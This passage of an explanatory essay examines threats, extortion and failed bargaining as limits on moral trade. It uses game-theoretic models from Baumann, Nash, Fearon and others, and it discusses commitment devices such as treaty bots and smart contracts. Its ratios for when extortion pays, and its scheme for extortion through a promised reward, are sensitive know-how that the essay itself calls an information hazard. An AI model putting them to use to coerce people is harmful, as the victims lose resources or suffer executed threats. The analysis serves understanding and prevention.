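# Threats, extortion and destructive conflict as limits on the gains from compromise

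## What compromise offers and how a threat differs from a trade

Gains from compromise are the amount by which an agreement leaves each party better off, by its own values, than having no agreement. Ordinary trade produces them when two people with different tastes swap goods and both end up better off. Some philosophers and researchers think that people who disagree about morality could do the same, and that groups with very different ideals could divide the distant future between them instead of fighting over all of it. Threats are one of the main reasons for doubting this. A group that can create things others find terrible can demand concessions for not creating them, and the others may then wish they had never had to deal with that group.

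In this debate, value means whatever a given moral view counts as good, and disvalue means whatever it counts as bad, such as suffering. Disvalue is worse than a lack of value. Someone who wants the universe full of happy people would see a galaxy full of misery as worse than an empty one, which to them has no value.

### Dividing the galaxies

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a simple example of the gains from compromise in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose that most people in some future society hold fairly ordinary moral views and would be content with a "common-sense utopia", a rich and happy society along familiar lines. One galaxy is ample room for it. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who think that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so every further galaxy of happy beings makes the future better. If the majority takes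 the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

The minority could be very small. It does not have to persuade or outvote the majority, which has little use for the galaxies it is giving up and should accept little in return. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. Although he owns a small fraction of the world's wealth, he could buy most of the coins, since most owners would rather have his money. The morally motivated group they have in mind could be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

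This matters to them because they doubt that most people will ever converge on the right moral view, even with superintelligent advisers, and because they think only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value. The prospects would be poor if nearly everyone had to aim at the good, but they look much better if a minority can get what it cares about through trade. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill calls such trade the most likely way of getting close to the best future. He also lists three challenges to it, including threats.

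Another of the three applies even without threats. Some people may hold resource-linear values, on which twice the resources produce twice the value, without limit. Two such groups with different aims both want all the galaxies, and neither can give any up without losing value in proportion. They can still gain if the same resources serve both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build one society that is blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such overlaps will be rare among linear views, because the most efficient way to satisfy each view is likely to be very specific.

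### What happens without a deal

The general argument predates the galaxies example. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013), which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, illustrates it with two factions racing for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means losing most wild habitats. If total victory is worth 100 to each side, defeat is worth 0, and the sides are equally strong, each can expect 50 from a fight.

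But the ecologists care more about the diversity of species, and about large and majestic animals, than about the number of termites. So the welfarists could propose removing 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might rate this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

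The two fifties are the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. This point largely determines what each gets from a deal. In another version the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. For illustration, Tomasik assumes that the best available deals lie on a curve where the ecologists' score equals 100 minus the square of the welfarists' score divided by 100. He then applies John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. The ecologists end up with about 88 and the welfarists with about 34. Tomasik accepts the uncomfortable implication that bargains reflect power, whatever our intuitions about fairness.

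A party that can make failure worse for the other side can therefore improve its own terms. Suppose Tomasik's curve and the 80–20 odds stay the same, but the ecologists can commit, at no loss to themselves, to filling the world with animal suffering if the talks break down. The welfarists score that outcome at minus 60, far below defeat. Nash's rule now gives the welfarists about 13 and the ecologists about 98. Even though the ecologists never carry out the threat, this compromise leaves the welfarists worse off than a fight without the threat, which would have given them 20.

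Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares greatly about animals and somewhat about poverty, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and thinks that animals do not matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better as a result.

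Ord measures such deals against a default, meaning what would happen if the two did not trade. A deal is open to them only if both prefer it to the default. The default is one kind of baseline, the state of affairs against which an act counts as a harm or a benefit. The default is hard to check, because Victoria has to trust that Paul was not about to give up meat anyway, and Paul may not know this himself. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks that contract law cannot provide it. He also sees that someone who gives animals no moral weight might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He does not expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if they believed the offers were making things worse.

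That reply assumes that the buyer can walk away and lose nothing by it. The victim of a threat cannot.

### Alice, Bob and the animals

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he does not value. Some invented numbers help to distinguish this from similar cases. Suppose Bob scores the world at 100 if Alice mistreats no animals. The mistreatment would lower his score by 30, and giving her the resources would lower it by 10.

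A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, where the harm would not otherwise be worth doing. Suppose Alice already runs a farm that mistreats animals, because it earns her money. If Bob pays her to close it, and she prefers the payment to the profit, they have made a trade. If she is instead about to open such a farm for the money, and tells Bob without asking for anything, she has given a warning. The warning changes only what Bob knows, though he may well respond by offering a trade. If Alice has no use for a farm and would lose money on one, but declares that she will open it unless Bob pays, she is making a threat.

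| Bob's score for the world | If Alice could get nothing from Bob | If Bob pays | If Bob does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Warning | 70 | no demand | 70 |
| Threat | 100 | 90 | 70, if Alice carries it out |

Bob hands over 10 and ends at 90 whether he trades with Alice or gives in to her threat, but the baseline differs. The trade lifts him from 70 to 90. Under the threat he starts at 100, so he falls to 90 if he gives in and to 70 if he refuses. As Moorhouse and MacAskill put it, whatever he does, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never been in the picture. If Bob gives in, Alice has extorted him, meaning she has used a threat to get a concession that leaves him worse off than he would be if she were absent. If he refuses and she opens the farm, the result is an executed threat.

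Bob loses 30 by refusing only if Alice carries out her threat. Once he has refused, opening the farm would only lose her money, so she has good reason to drop the plan. Her threat therefore needs a credible commitment, meaning that she binds her future conduct in a way Bob has reason to believe. MacAskill suggests that future groups might do this by modifying themselves or by entering into binding commitments. The hope for trade relies on much the same tools. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, so that parties who distrust each other can still deal. But a party that can bind itself to keep a promise can probably also bind itself to carry out a threat.

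Alice could also threaten to destroy something that Bob loves, or to withhold some good that she could produce with few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these threats less worrying because they think a threat to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources. They note, however, that today's law offers far less protection against threats to withhold a great good.

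Plain threats to harm are also hard to outlaw. Bob knows what the farm would do to the animals, but he may not know whether Alice would have opened it anyway, and she has an incentive to claim that she would. Legal systems do punish threats of violence and other crimes, and they recognise duress, where someone signs a contract with no reasonable alternative, but the threshold is high. Bob breaks no law if he asks Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that legal systems so far do not exclude every value-destroying threat, and they suspect that an objective line may be very hard to draw. They also doubt that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

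### Three kinds of loss

Threats and failed bargaining can cost people in three separate ways: through resources handed over, threats carried out, and agreements never reached.

When Bob gives in to Alice's threat, he loses resources and she gains them. The world is worse off only if Bob would have used them better than Alice will. Moorhouse and MacAskill fear that this will often be the case, because people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. Such people could lose most of what they own to extortion without anyone ever carrying out a threat.

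Carrying out a threat is worse in kind, because it uses resources to produce something that one party hates and the other never wanted for its own sake. How much worse depends on the moral view. On views that weigh bad outcomes much more heavily than good ones, using even a small share of resources this way could cancel most of the value of the future.

Missed agreements may be common, even though they leave no identifiable victim. Tomasik wonders why two equally matched bull seals fight over a harem of 100 cows when they could take 50 each and go uninjured. Perhaps fighting is easier than reliably estimating who would win, and each side has a motive to deceive the other about its strength. People miss such deals too. Ord describes two colleagues, each about to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a gun-control fight, who would both prefer to see the $2,000 go to Oxfam. Repledge, a website meant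 to match donors to opposing American parties in this way, went offline before the 2012 election without arranging a single trade, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. People who share moral aims can also lose out by failing to reach an agreement. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. It argues that people who each prefer to spend on themselves could all be better off if they agreed to fund such things together.

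The possibility of extortion probably adds to these failures. To strike a moral trade, Victoria has to show Paul how much she cares about animals, and anyone who knows that also knows what to threaten her with. A cautious person might keep her values to herself and forgo the trade, so the gains would be lost even if nobody made a threat.

### Why so little is public

Moorhouse and MacAskill write that they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance", and their Forethought essay gives threats only a few paragraphs. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that the essay's series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and adds that he and MacAskill do not think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

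They call the public writing on threats very limited and point to two pieces from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing large-scale suffering: a research agenda introduced by Jesse Clifton and an essay by Tobias Baumann on deflecting threats. They explain that simply learning about the topic can make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to spread their work. An analysis of which threats work best, for example, would be as useful to Alice as to Bob. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of risk an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, which summarises his scheme, describes one variety, the attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea increases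 the risk.

The reluctance is reasonable, but it makes the subject hard to judge. The literature may be thin because the problem is minor, or because the people who understand it best think it too dangerous to discuss. Some researchers may have studied it in far more detail than anyone has published, and outsiders cannot check that work.

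## When extortion pays and why threats are carried out, according to game theory

Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* is one of the few public attempts to work out when a threat is worth making. In his example, a different Alice and Bob each have $10,000, care only about money, and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

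### Baumann's three ratios

If Bob pays, Alice has 11,000 and Bob has 9,000. If nothing happens, because Alice makes no threat or drops it, both keep 10,000. If Bob refuses and Alice presses the button, she has 9,500 and he has nothing. Baumann writes a, b and c for these outcomes, with a subscript 1 for the threatener and 2 for the victim, and builds three ratios from them:

- r₁ = (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁) = 1,000 / 500 = 2. This is what Alice gains if Bob pays, divided by what she loses if she presses the button.
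- r₂ = (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂) = 1,000 / 9,000, or about 0.11. This is what Bob loses by paying, divided by how much more he loses if she presses it.
- t = (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁) = 10,000 / 500 = 20. This is the threat ratio, the harm to the victim divided by the cost to the threatener.

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1. He calls these conditions heuristics and supports them with examples, not a proof. Alice's threat easily meets all three.

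Changing one number in the example can make each condition fail. If pressing the button costs Alice 5,000 instead of 500, r₁ falls to 0.2, and she must risk 5,000 for a chance to gain 1,000. If she demands 9,000 instead of 1,000, r₂ rises to 9. Paying would then leave Bob almost as poor as he would be if she pressed the button, so he may as well refuse and hope that she is bluffing. If pressing the button would wipe out Alice's own 10,000, t falls to 1, and Bob can doubt that she would ruin herself to ruin him. Baumann finds it intuitive that extortion would fail in this case, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to it.

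That change also lowers r₁ to 0.1, so it does not isolate the threat ratio. No change can isolate it when a dollar is worth the same to both sides, because the definitions then imply that t = r₁ × (1 + 1/r₂), so any threat with r₁ above 1 and r₂ below 1 has a threat ratio above 2. The threat ratio is a separate condition only if the two sides value the thing demanded differently. Suppose Alice wants a painting that is worth 1,000 to her and 10 to Bob, and she can do him 400 of damage at a cost of 500 to herself. Then r₁ is 2, r₂ is about 0.03 and t is 0.8. But Alice could get the painting more reliably by offering Bob 20 for it.

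### How often the victim has to pay

Baumann's ratios leave out the chance that Bob pays. The following calculation uses his numbers but is not his result. Suppose Bob pays with probability p, and Alice always presses the button if he refuses. On average she gains 1,000 × p and loses 500 × (1 − p), so the threat is profitable if p is above one third. In general, it is profitable if p is above 1/(1 + r₁). A threatener with a high r₁ can therefore make money even if most victims refuse.

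If Bob gives in with probability p = 0.9, Alice makes 850 on average. The expected transfer from Bob to her is 900. But one time in ten she presses the button, which destroys 10,500 between them, so the expected destruction is 1,050, more than the expected transfer. The transfer exceeds the destruction only if p is above about 91%. When p is near one third, where the threat barely pays, the expected destruction is about 7,000. Alice has no reason to mind, since Bob bears 10,000 of every 10,500 lost.

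Bob faces a similar calculation. If he expects Alice to press the button with probability s after a refusal, refusing costs him 10,000 × s on average, so he should pay 1,000 only if s is above 10%. This threshold is the demand divided by the harm, so it would be 0.1% if she asked for 10 dollars and 90% if she asked for 9,000.

| Version of the example | r₁ | r₂ | t | Threat pays if Bob yields more often than | Bob should pay if Alice would press more often than |
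|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 33% | 10% |
| Pressing costs Alice 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 | 83% | 10% |
| Pressing costs Alice 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 91% | 10% |
| Alice demands 9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 5% | 90% |
| Alice demands 10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Bob has a counterthreat | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 71% | 9% |

Baumann uses the demand for 10 dollars to show how a small r₂ makes Bob willing to pay. But the table shows that Alice has to be almost certain that he will give in, because 10 dollars hardly justifies the risk of having to press a button that costs her 500. She faces a similar tradeoff in choosing the size of the threat. If she could destroy only half of Bob's money, at half the cost to herself, r₁ would double to 4, but Bob would pay only if he thought she was at least 20% likely to carry out the threat. Baumann concludes that threateners would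 not necessarily make their threats as big as possible, and he would like a better formal account of how they would choose.

In Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob can make a counterthreat because he has a button that destroys 2,000 of Alice's money and 1,000 of his own. Alice's button alone would cost her 500 and Bob 10,000. If Bob is certain to press his in reply, pressing hers in effect costs her 2,500 and him 11,000, which leaves him in debt. Her threat would now do more damage to Bob, but she has five times as much to lose by carrying it out. Baumann uses the same reasoning to explain why neither side in the Cold War could sensibly have demanded money under threat of a nuclear strike.

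Alice can gain from extortion only if Bob can give her something she wants. Baumann imagines that Bob has a PhD instead of money, and that Alice's button would annul it and erase his memory of it. The harm would be great, but Alice would gain nothing because Bob cannot hand over his PhD.

Other people's reactions can change all of these numbers. Suppose that a reputation for ruthlessness is worth 600 to Alice in later dealings. Pressing the button then leaves her 100 better off, so she would do it even without a prior commitment. Giving in may cost Bob much more than the first demand. If paying once would bring ten more demands of 1,000, the total is 11,000, which is more than the button could destroy. Baumann expects, without much confidence, that a reputation for making threats usually hurts the threatener because others stop cooperating with her. Gang members and school bullies seem to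 gain status from carrying threats out.

### How a threat changes a bargain without anyone carrying it out

Alice's demand for 1,000 is arbitrary. John Nash gave a way to calculate how much a threat is worth when both sides bargain rationally. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends his earlier theory of bargaining to situations that involve threats. An earlier version, written for the RAND Corporation (Nash, 1950), derives the solution in two ways. One starts from general properties that any solution ought to have and deduces that only one result fits them. The other models the negotiation itself as a game, step by step.

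The bargaining rule that Tomasik applied to the ecologists and the welfarists takes the disagreement point as given. In an extension called variable-threat bargaining, each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the two choices together set the disagreement point. The sides then share the gains relative to that point.

Suppose Alice and Bob can earn 100 from a joint venture and divide it however they like. If they fail to agree, each can walk away or sabotage the other. If Alice sabotages Bob, she loses 10 and he loses 30. If Bob sabotages Alice, he loses 20 and she loses 10.

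| If the talks fail | Bob walks away | Bob sabotages Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | Alice 30, Bob 30 | Alice 20, Bob 10 |
| Alice sabotages Bob | Alice 20, Bob 0 | Alice 10, Bob −20 |

When money can pass freely between Alice and Bob, Nash's rule gives each of them half of the 100, plus or minus half of the gap between their payoffs at the disagreement point. Alice therefore wants that point to put her as far ahead of Bob as possible, however good or bad it is in itself, and Bob wants the opposite. Her sabotage would move the gap by 20 in her favour. Bob's would also move it in her favour, by 10, because it hurts him more than it hurts her. So she threatens sabotage and he does not. The disagreement point is then 20 for her and 0 for him, and they agree on 60 for Alice and 40 for Bob. If neither could sabotage the other, they would have taken 50 each, so her threat moves 10 from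 Bob to her without being carried out.

In this kind of bargain, a threat gains the threatener half the difference between the harm it would do and what it would cost to carry out. The threatener therefore gains only if the harm is greater than the cost, which gives Baumann's condition on the threat ratio a firmer basis than his own example does. Alice's original button would gain her half the difference between 10,000 and 500, or 4,750, which is almost five times what she asked for. Bob's counterthreat would lower this only to 4,250.

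In *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai point out that the major solutions for bargaining with variable threats, including those of Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, all give the same answer when two people know everything about the game and can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai split such a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the example, the cooperative part is the 100 that Alice and Bob can earn together, and the competitive part is the contest over the gap.

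The theory relies on the strong assumptions that Alice can bind herself to sabotage that would leave her 10 worse off, and that Bob knows exactly what she can do and how much she would lose by doing it. Under those conditions the two always reach a deal, so the theory can explain why people give in to threats but not why anyone ever carries one out.

### Why anyone carries a threat out

In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann asks whether two agents who could predict each other perfectly would ever carry out a threat, and sketches an argument that they would not. If Alice foresees that Bob will give in, she never has to carry out her threat, and if she foresees that he will refuse, she has no reason to make it. Carrying out a threat therefore seems to require that one side predicted wrongly, or committed itself without first predicting how the other would respond.

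The political scientist James Fearon studies the same puzzle for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts from the fact that wars are costly for both sides. Suppose that two states dispute 100 dollars. They can divide it peacefully, or each can pay 20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 30 to each (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 30. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range. If state A wins with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of what is at stake, A's share in this range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. The range exists whenever fighting is costly, both sides know that there is some true probability of victory, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the stakes.

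The same is true of Alice and Bob after he refuses her demand. Bob would rather pay any sum below 10,000 than have her press the button, and Alice would rather accept any payment, or even pay up to 500 herself, than press it.

On Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan objected to the idea that every side can expect more from compromise than from conflict, arguing that some people have a comparative advantage in conflict. Such an advantage affects the terms of a deal more than whether a deal is possible. If state A in Fearon's example has a 90% chance of winning, fighting is worth 70 to A and minus 10 to B, so a settlement that gives A 80 and B 20 still suits both. As one reader replied to Caplan, each side can take what it expected from the conflict, and the two can share what fighting would have consumed. There may be no settlement that suits both if one side enjoys hurting the other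 enough to outweigh the costs of fighting.

Fearon accepts two explanations for why rational leaders might fail to find a deal that exists. The leaders may have private information and an incentive to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He also considers a third explanation, that the stakes cannot be divided, but finds it weaker.

### Private information and bluffing

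If each of Fearon's two states is sure it would win, each values war at 80, and no division of 100 gives both of them 80. But two sides with different information could in principle share it and reach a common estimate of who would win. Fearon argues that differences in information therefore explain little about why states fight unless something also stops them from sharing what they know. Each state has a reason not to share, because one that admits it is weak or unwilling to fight will get a worse deal. So states exaggerate, and others learn to discount what they hear.

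Fearon's example is the July 1914 crisis. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning did little to change minds in Berlin, because German leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Germany's chancellor concealed how strongly he supported Austria's plans because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, and for the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

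Sometimes a state cannot prove its strength to a rival without weakening itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence than the Russians, put his chances at about even if Japan attacked at once. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, its plan might have stopped working.

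The same problem makes it rational for an extortionist to risk a refusal. Suppose that nine Bobs in ten would pay up to 1,000, the tenth would pay no more than 500, and Alice cannot tell them apart. If she asks for 500, everyone pays and she makes 500. If she asks for 1,000, she makes 850 on average, as calculated above. So she asks for 1,000, even though this means ruining one Bob in ten. The tenth Bob cannot save himself by telling her the truth, because the other nine would say the same thing to get the lower price. Fearon proves the equivalent result for states. If a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side learns nothing from it, and the risk of war does not change.

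A state can make its word more believable through steps such as moving troops or making a public promise that would embarrass its leaders if they broke it. Such a signal works only if a bluffing state would not want to send it, and the clearest way to ensure that is to run a real risk of war. States may even fight to send a signal to others. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens fought losing wars against much larger powers partly to show that they were hard to subjugate. Similarly, an extortionist may carry out a threat against one victim to convince the next to take the threat seriously.

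### Deals that nobody can enforce

Even two sides with no secrets may fail to agree if neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other's promise to keep the peace.

In his model, this problem rules out every workable deal when the advantage of striking first is large enough. In the earlier example, with 100 dollars to divide and a war that costs each side 20, if whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, each state can get 55 by striking first. Each then needs at least 55 to keep the peace, which adds up to more than 100. If the first attacker wins only 65% of the time, each needs 45, and a narrow range of stable deals survives. Fearon doubts that the advantage of surprise is often large enough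 to rule out peace. He thinks it more often does harm by shrinking the range of stable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

Fearon finds wars over a coming shift in power more common. Suppose two states, A and B, divide an income of 1 every year, and each values next year's income at nine tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. B has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from next year on. A war costs B 2. If B fights now, it can expect 5, which is 70% of 10, minus 2. If it waits, A will be able to demand nine tenths of the income every year, because a war fought next year would be worth only 1 to B. Even if A gives B all of the first year's income to keep the peace, B can expect only 1.9, so it attacks. Both states would prefer a permanent split that gave B 0.6 a year, worth 6 to B, over war, but A cannot bind itself to keep to that split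 once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that B may attack even if it does not fear a later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to a race to build superintelligent AI. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, because a country about to fall far behind would have reason to strike before that happens.

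Extortion has a similar problem, because Alice still has the button after Bob pays. If she cannot commit to never threatening him again, she can demand another 1,000 at any time. Bob may then refuse a demand that he would have met if it had been the only one. For extortion to go smoothly, the victim must believe both that the threatener will press the button if he refuses and that she will leave him alone if he pays.

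Fearon argues that there are usually ways to divide stakes that look indivisible. States can pay each other or link one issue to another, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts to avoid wars between families. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The princes could not take turns because people at home would never have accepted alternating kings. Powell (2006) goes further and treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. Both sides would do better with a lottery than with war, but the loser has to accept the result, and the stronger side may fight anyway if it loses the draw.

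### Two commitments that cannot both hold

Commitments can cause trouble, just as the inability to make them can. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) studied the tactics of getting a larger share, leaving aside the search for mutually profitable adjustments. His settings run from wage talks to a driver taking the right of way from a taxi. One tactic is to commit yourself to your terms so that the other side has to choose between them and no deal. This goes wrong if both sides do it at once.

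Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen modelled this in 2008. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* reports their finding that when commitments can be attempted only before the talks and are not certain to succeed, both sides may unavoidably attempt aggressive commitments that clash. A simplified game with invented numbers shows why. Alice and Bob will split 100 equally if neither is committed. Before the talks, each can try to commit to accepting nothing less than the whole sum, and each attempt succeeds 80% of the time. If only one of them is committed, the other gives way. If both are, they get nothing.

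If Bob does not try to commit, Alice expects 90 by trying and 50 by not trying. If he does try, she expects 18 by trying and 10 by not trying. Trying is better for her whatever Bob does, and the same is true for him. So both try, without either misjudging anything or lying, and 64% of the time both succeed and lose everything. Each expects 18, whereas each would have got 50 if neither had tried.

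Alice has a reason to attempt a commitment because Bob's attempt may fail, leaving hers as the only one that holds. If his were sure to work, she would gain nothing by making her own, so one side could bind itself and the other could give way without any loss. When both sides try, the chance of a clash is the square of the chance that a single attempt works, which is 25% if attempts work half the time and 90% if they work 95% of the time. Better commitment devices therefore make a clash more likely in this game until they are perfect, and even then a clash remains possible if neither side knows what the other is doing.

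A clash can be temporary. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study commitments that wear off at random times. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and hold out until one side's commitment lapses, then agree. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse quickly. A threat to destroy something leaves less room for a later agreement, since Bob cannot recover his money by giving way after Alice has pressed the button.

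In Baumann's example, Alice may commit to pressing the button if Bob refuses, while Bob commits to refusing. If only Alice commits, Bob loses 1,000, and if only Bob commits, he loses nothing. If both commit, Alice presses the button and destroys 10,500.

### What better technology might fix, and what it might make worse

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks whether competition will push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The answer depends partly on whether future technology will help rivals make deals, and Assadi discusses each of Fearon's two obstacles to such deals.

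Technology could greatly reduce the problem of private information. Today the United States would have trouble proving that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, because the evidence could help an enemy destroy them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day solve such problems. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders prove their resolve without risking war. Decision-makers might also be AIs, whose intentions others could inspect more easily than a human's. Assadi thinks people would invest in such tools, as they already invest in a good reputation, but warns that technology might improve deception instead.

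In the example with ten Bobs, nothing would be destroyed if Alice could read minds. She would ask the tenth Bob for 500 and the rest for 1,000, and everyone would pay. The Bobs would lose 950 each on average instead of 1,900. But information can also make extortion profitable. Suppose that pressing the button would cost Alice 10,000 instead of 500, and that nine Bobs in ten would pay 1,000. If she cannot tell them apart, she would lose 100 on average per threat, so she leaves all ten alone. If she can, she threatens only the nine who will pay, and collects 1,000 from each. Her uncertainty about who would refuse had protected the nine. A good lie detector would help the Bobs if Alice were bluffing, but not if she would carry out her threat.

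Commitment is harder to judge. Assadi discusses environmental treaties under which each country would deposit a large sum and lose it if it broke the terms, and suggests that peace treaties could work the same way. Cryptographic escrow services can already hold money without any government's backing, though for now their typical customers are ransomware gangs and other criminals whom ordinary financial institutions turn away. Two rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots designed to enforce their agreement even if either side later changes its mind. Such devices could ease most of the commitment problems Fearon describes. A declining state would not need to attack a rising one that had bound itself to an agreement, and rivals for a throne could hold a lottery whose result would bind them.

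The same devices would make Alice's threats credible, and they might even let her extort people without threatening to hurt anyone. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the threat is to reward someone else. Suppose Bob's shop earns 50 a year. His rival Carol could cut his earnings to 20 by opening a branch next door, but she stays away because she would lose 5. Alice, an outsider, binds herself to pay Carol 10 if she opens the branch, unless Bob first pays Alice 12. Carol would now gain 5 by moving in. Bob would rather keep 38 than 20, so he pays. The scheme works only if Bob believes Alice would pay Carol even after he refused, when she would no longer have any reason to. Ramírez and colleagues note that smart contracts, blockchain programs that make payments automatically when their conditions are met, can make such promises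 credible. A law against threats of harm might not cover this scheme, because Alice has only offered to pay somebody.

Assadi doubts that commitment devices will be as reliable as some futurists expect. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which rewards programs that look innocent but hide malicious code, entrants had to write nuclear disarmament software that would check whether an object was a real warhead and seem to work during testing. The winning program could be made to approve an object with very little fissile material in it, so a country could claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. If two enemies built a treaty bot together, either could try the same trick. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code, but Assadi notes that if such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their code only about as well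 as we understand our brains.

In the model of clashing commitments, the dangerous commitment devices are those that work only some of the time. Whether more reliable devices would prevent clashes depends mostly on whether each side can see what the other has done before committing itself. Baumann finds no obvious solution even for two agents who can read each other's code perfectly. Alice might see that Bob will never pay and give up, or Bob might see that Alice will certainly press the button if he refuses, and pay. If only one of them can predict the other, the one who cannot may, surprisingly, have the advantage. An AI system that could predict Bob perfectly would know that his refusal was final, but Bob could not verify any commitment it claimed to have made.

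A reader of Baumann's list of research priorities pointed out that an agent can also choose not to learn what the other has committed to. Alice could declare that she will threaten Bob whatever he has committed to, and make this believable by never reading his code. Bob could likewise commit to refusing without reading hers. If both do so, Alice presses the button, although each could have learned the other's plan in time.

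## Whether creating disvalue is cheaper than creating value

Baumann's example simply stipulates that Alice can do 10,000 of damage for 500. Anyone who expects threats to work on a cosmic scale needs a reason to think that real prices would be similar, and the usual reason is that making the world worse is easier than making it better. People can mean at least four things by this:

- Destroying something takes less effort than building it.
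- Producing intense suffering takes fewer resources than producing equally intense happiness.
- A unit of suffering counts for more, morally, than a unit of happiness.
- A threatener can pick whichever harm the victim minds most.

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the idea that some bads take far fewer resources to create than compensating goods as an empirical view, and list it separately from moral views that give bads extra weight. Someone can accept any one of these views and reject the others.

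### Destroying and building

There are far more ways to arrange bricks as rubble than as a house, so knocking a house down takes little skill or energy. But destruction can take from a victim only what he has. If a total utilitarian owns a galaxy full of happy people, a threatener can destroy those people, but then the galaxy is empty and there is nothing left to take. There does not seem to be a similar limit on how bad an outcome can be. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in an essay in MacAskill's collection *Better Futures* (2025) that someone could apparently always make a terrible future twice as bad by making it larger or its suffering worse.

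Someone who wants to destroy something also has to reach it, and its owner can hide or guard it. If Alice instead threatens to create suffering, she can do it with her own resources on her own property, where Bob's guards can't stop her.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

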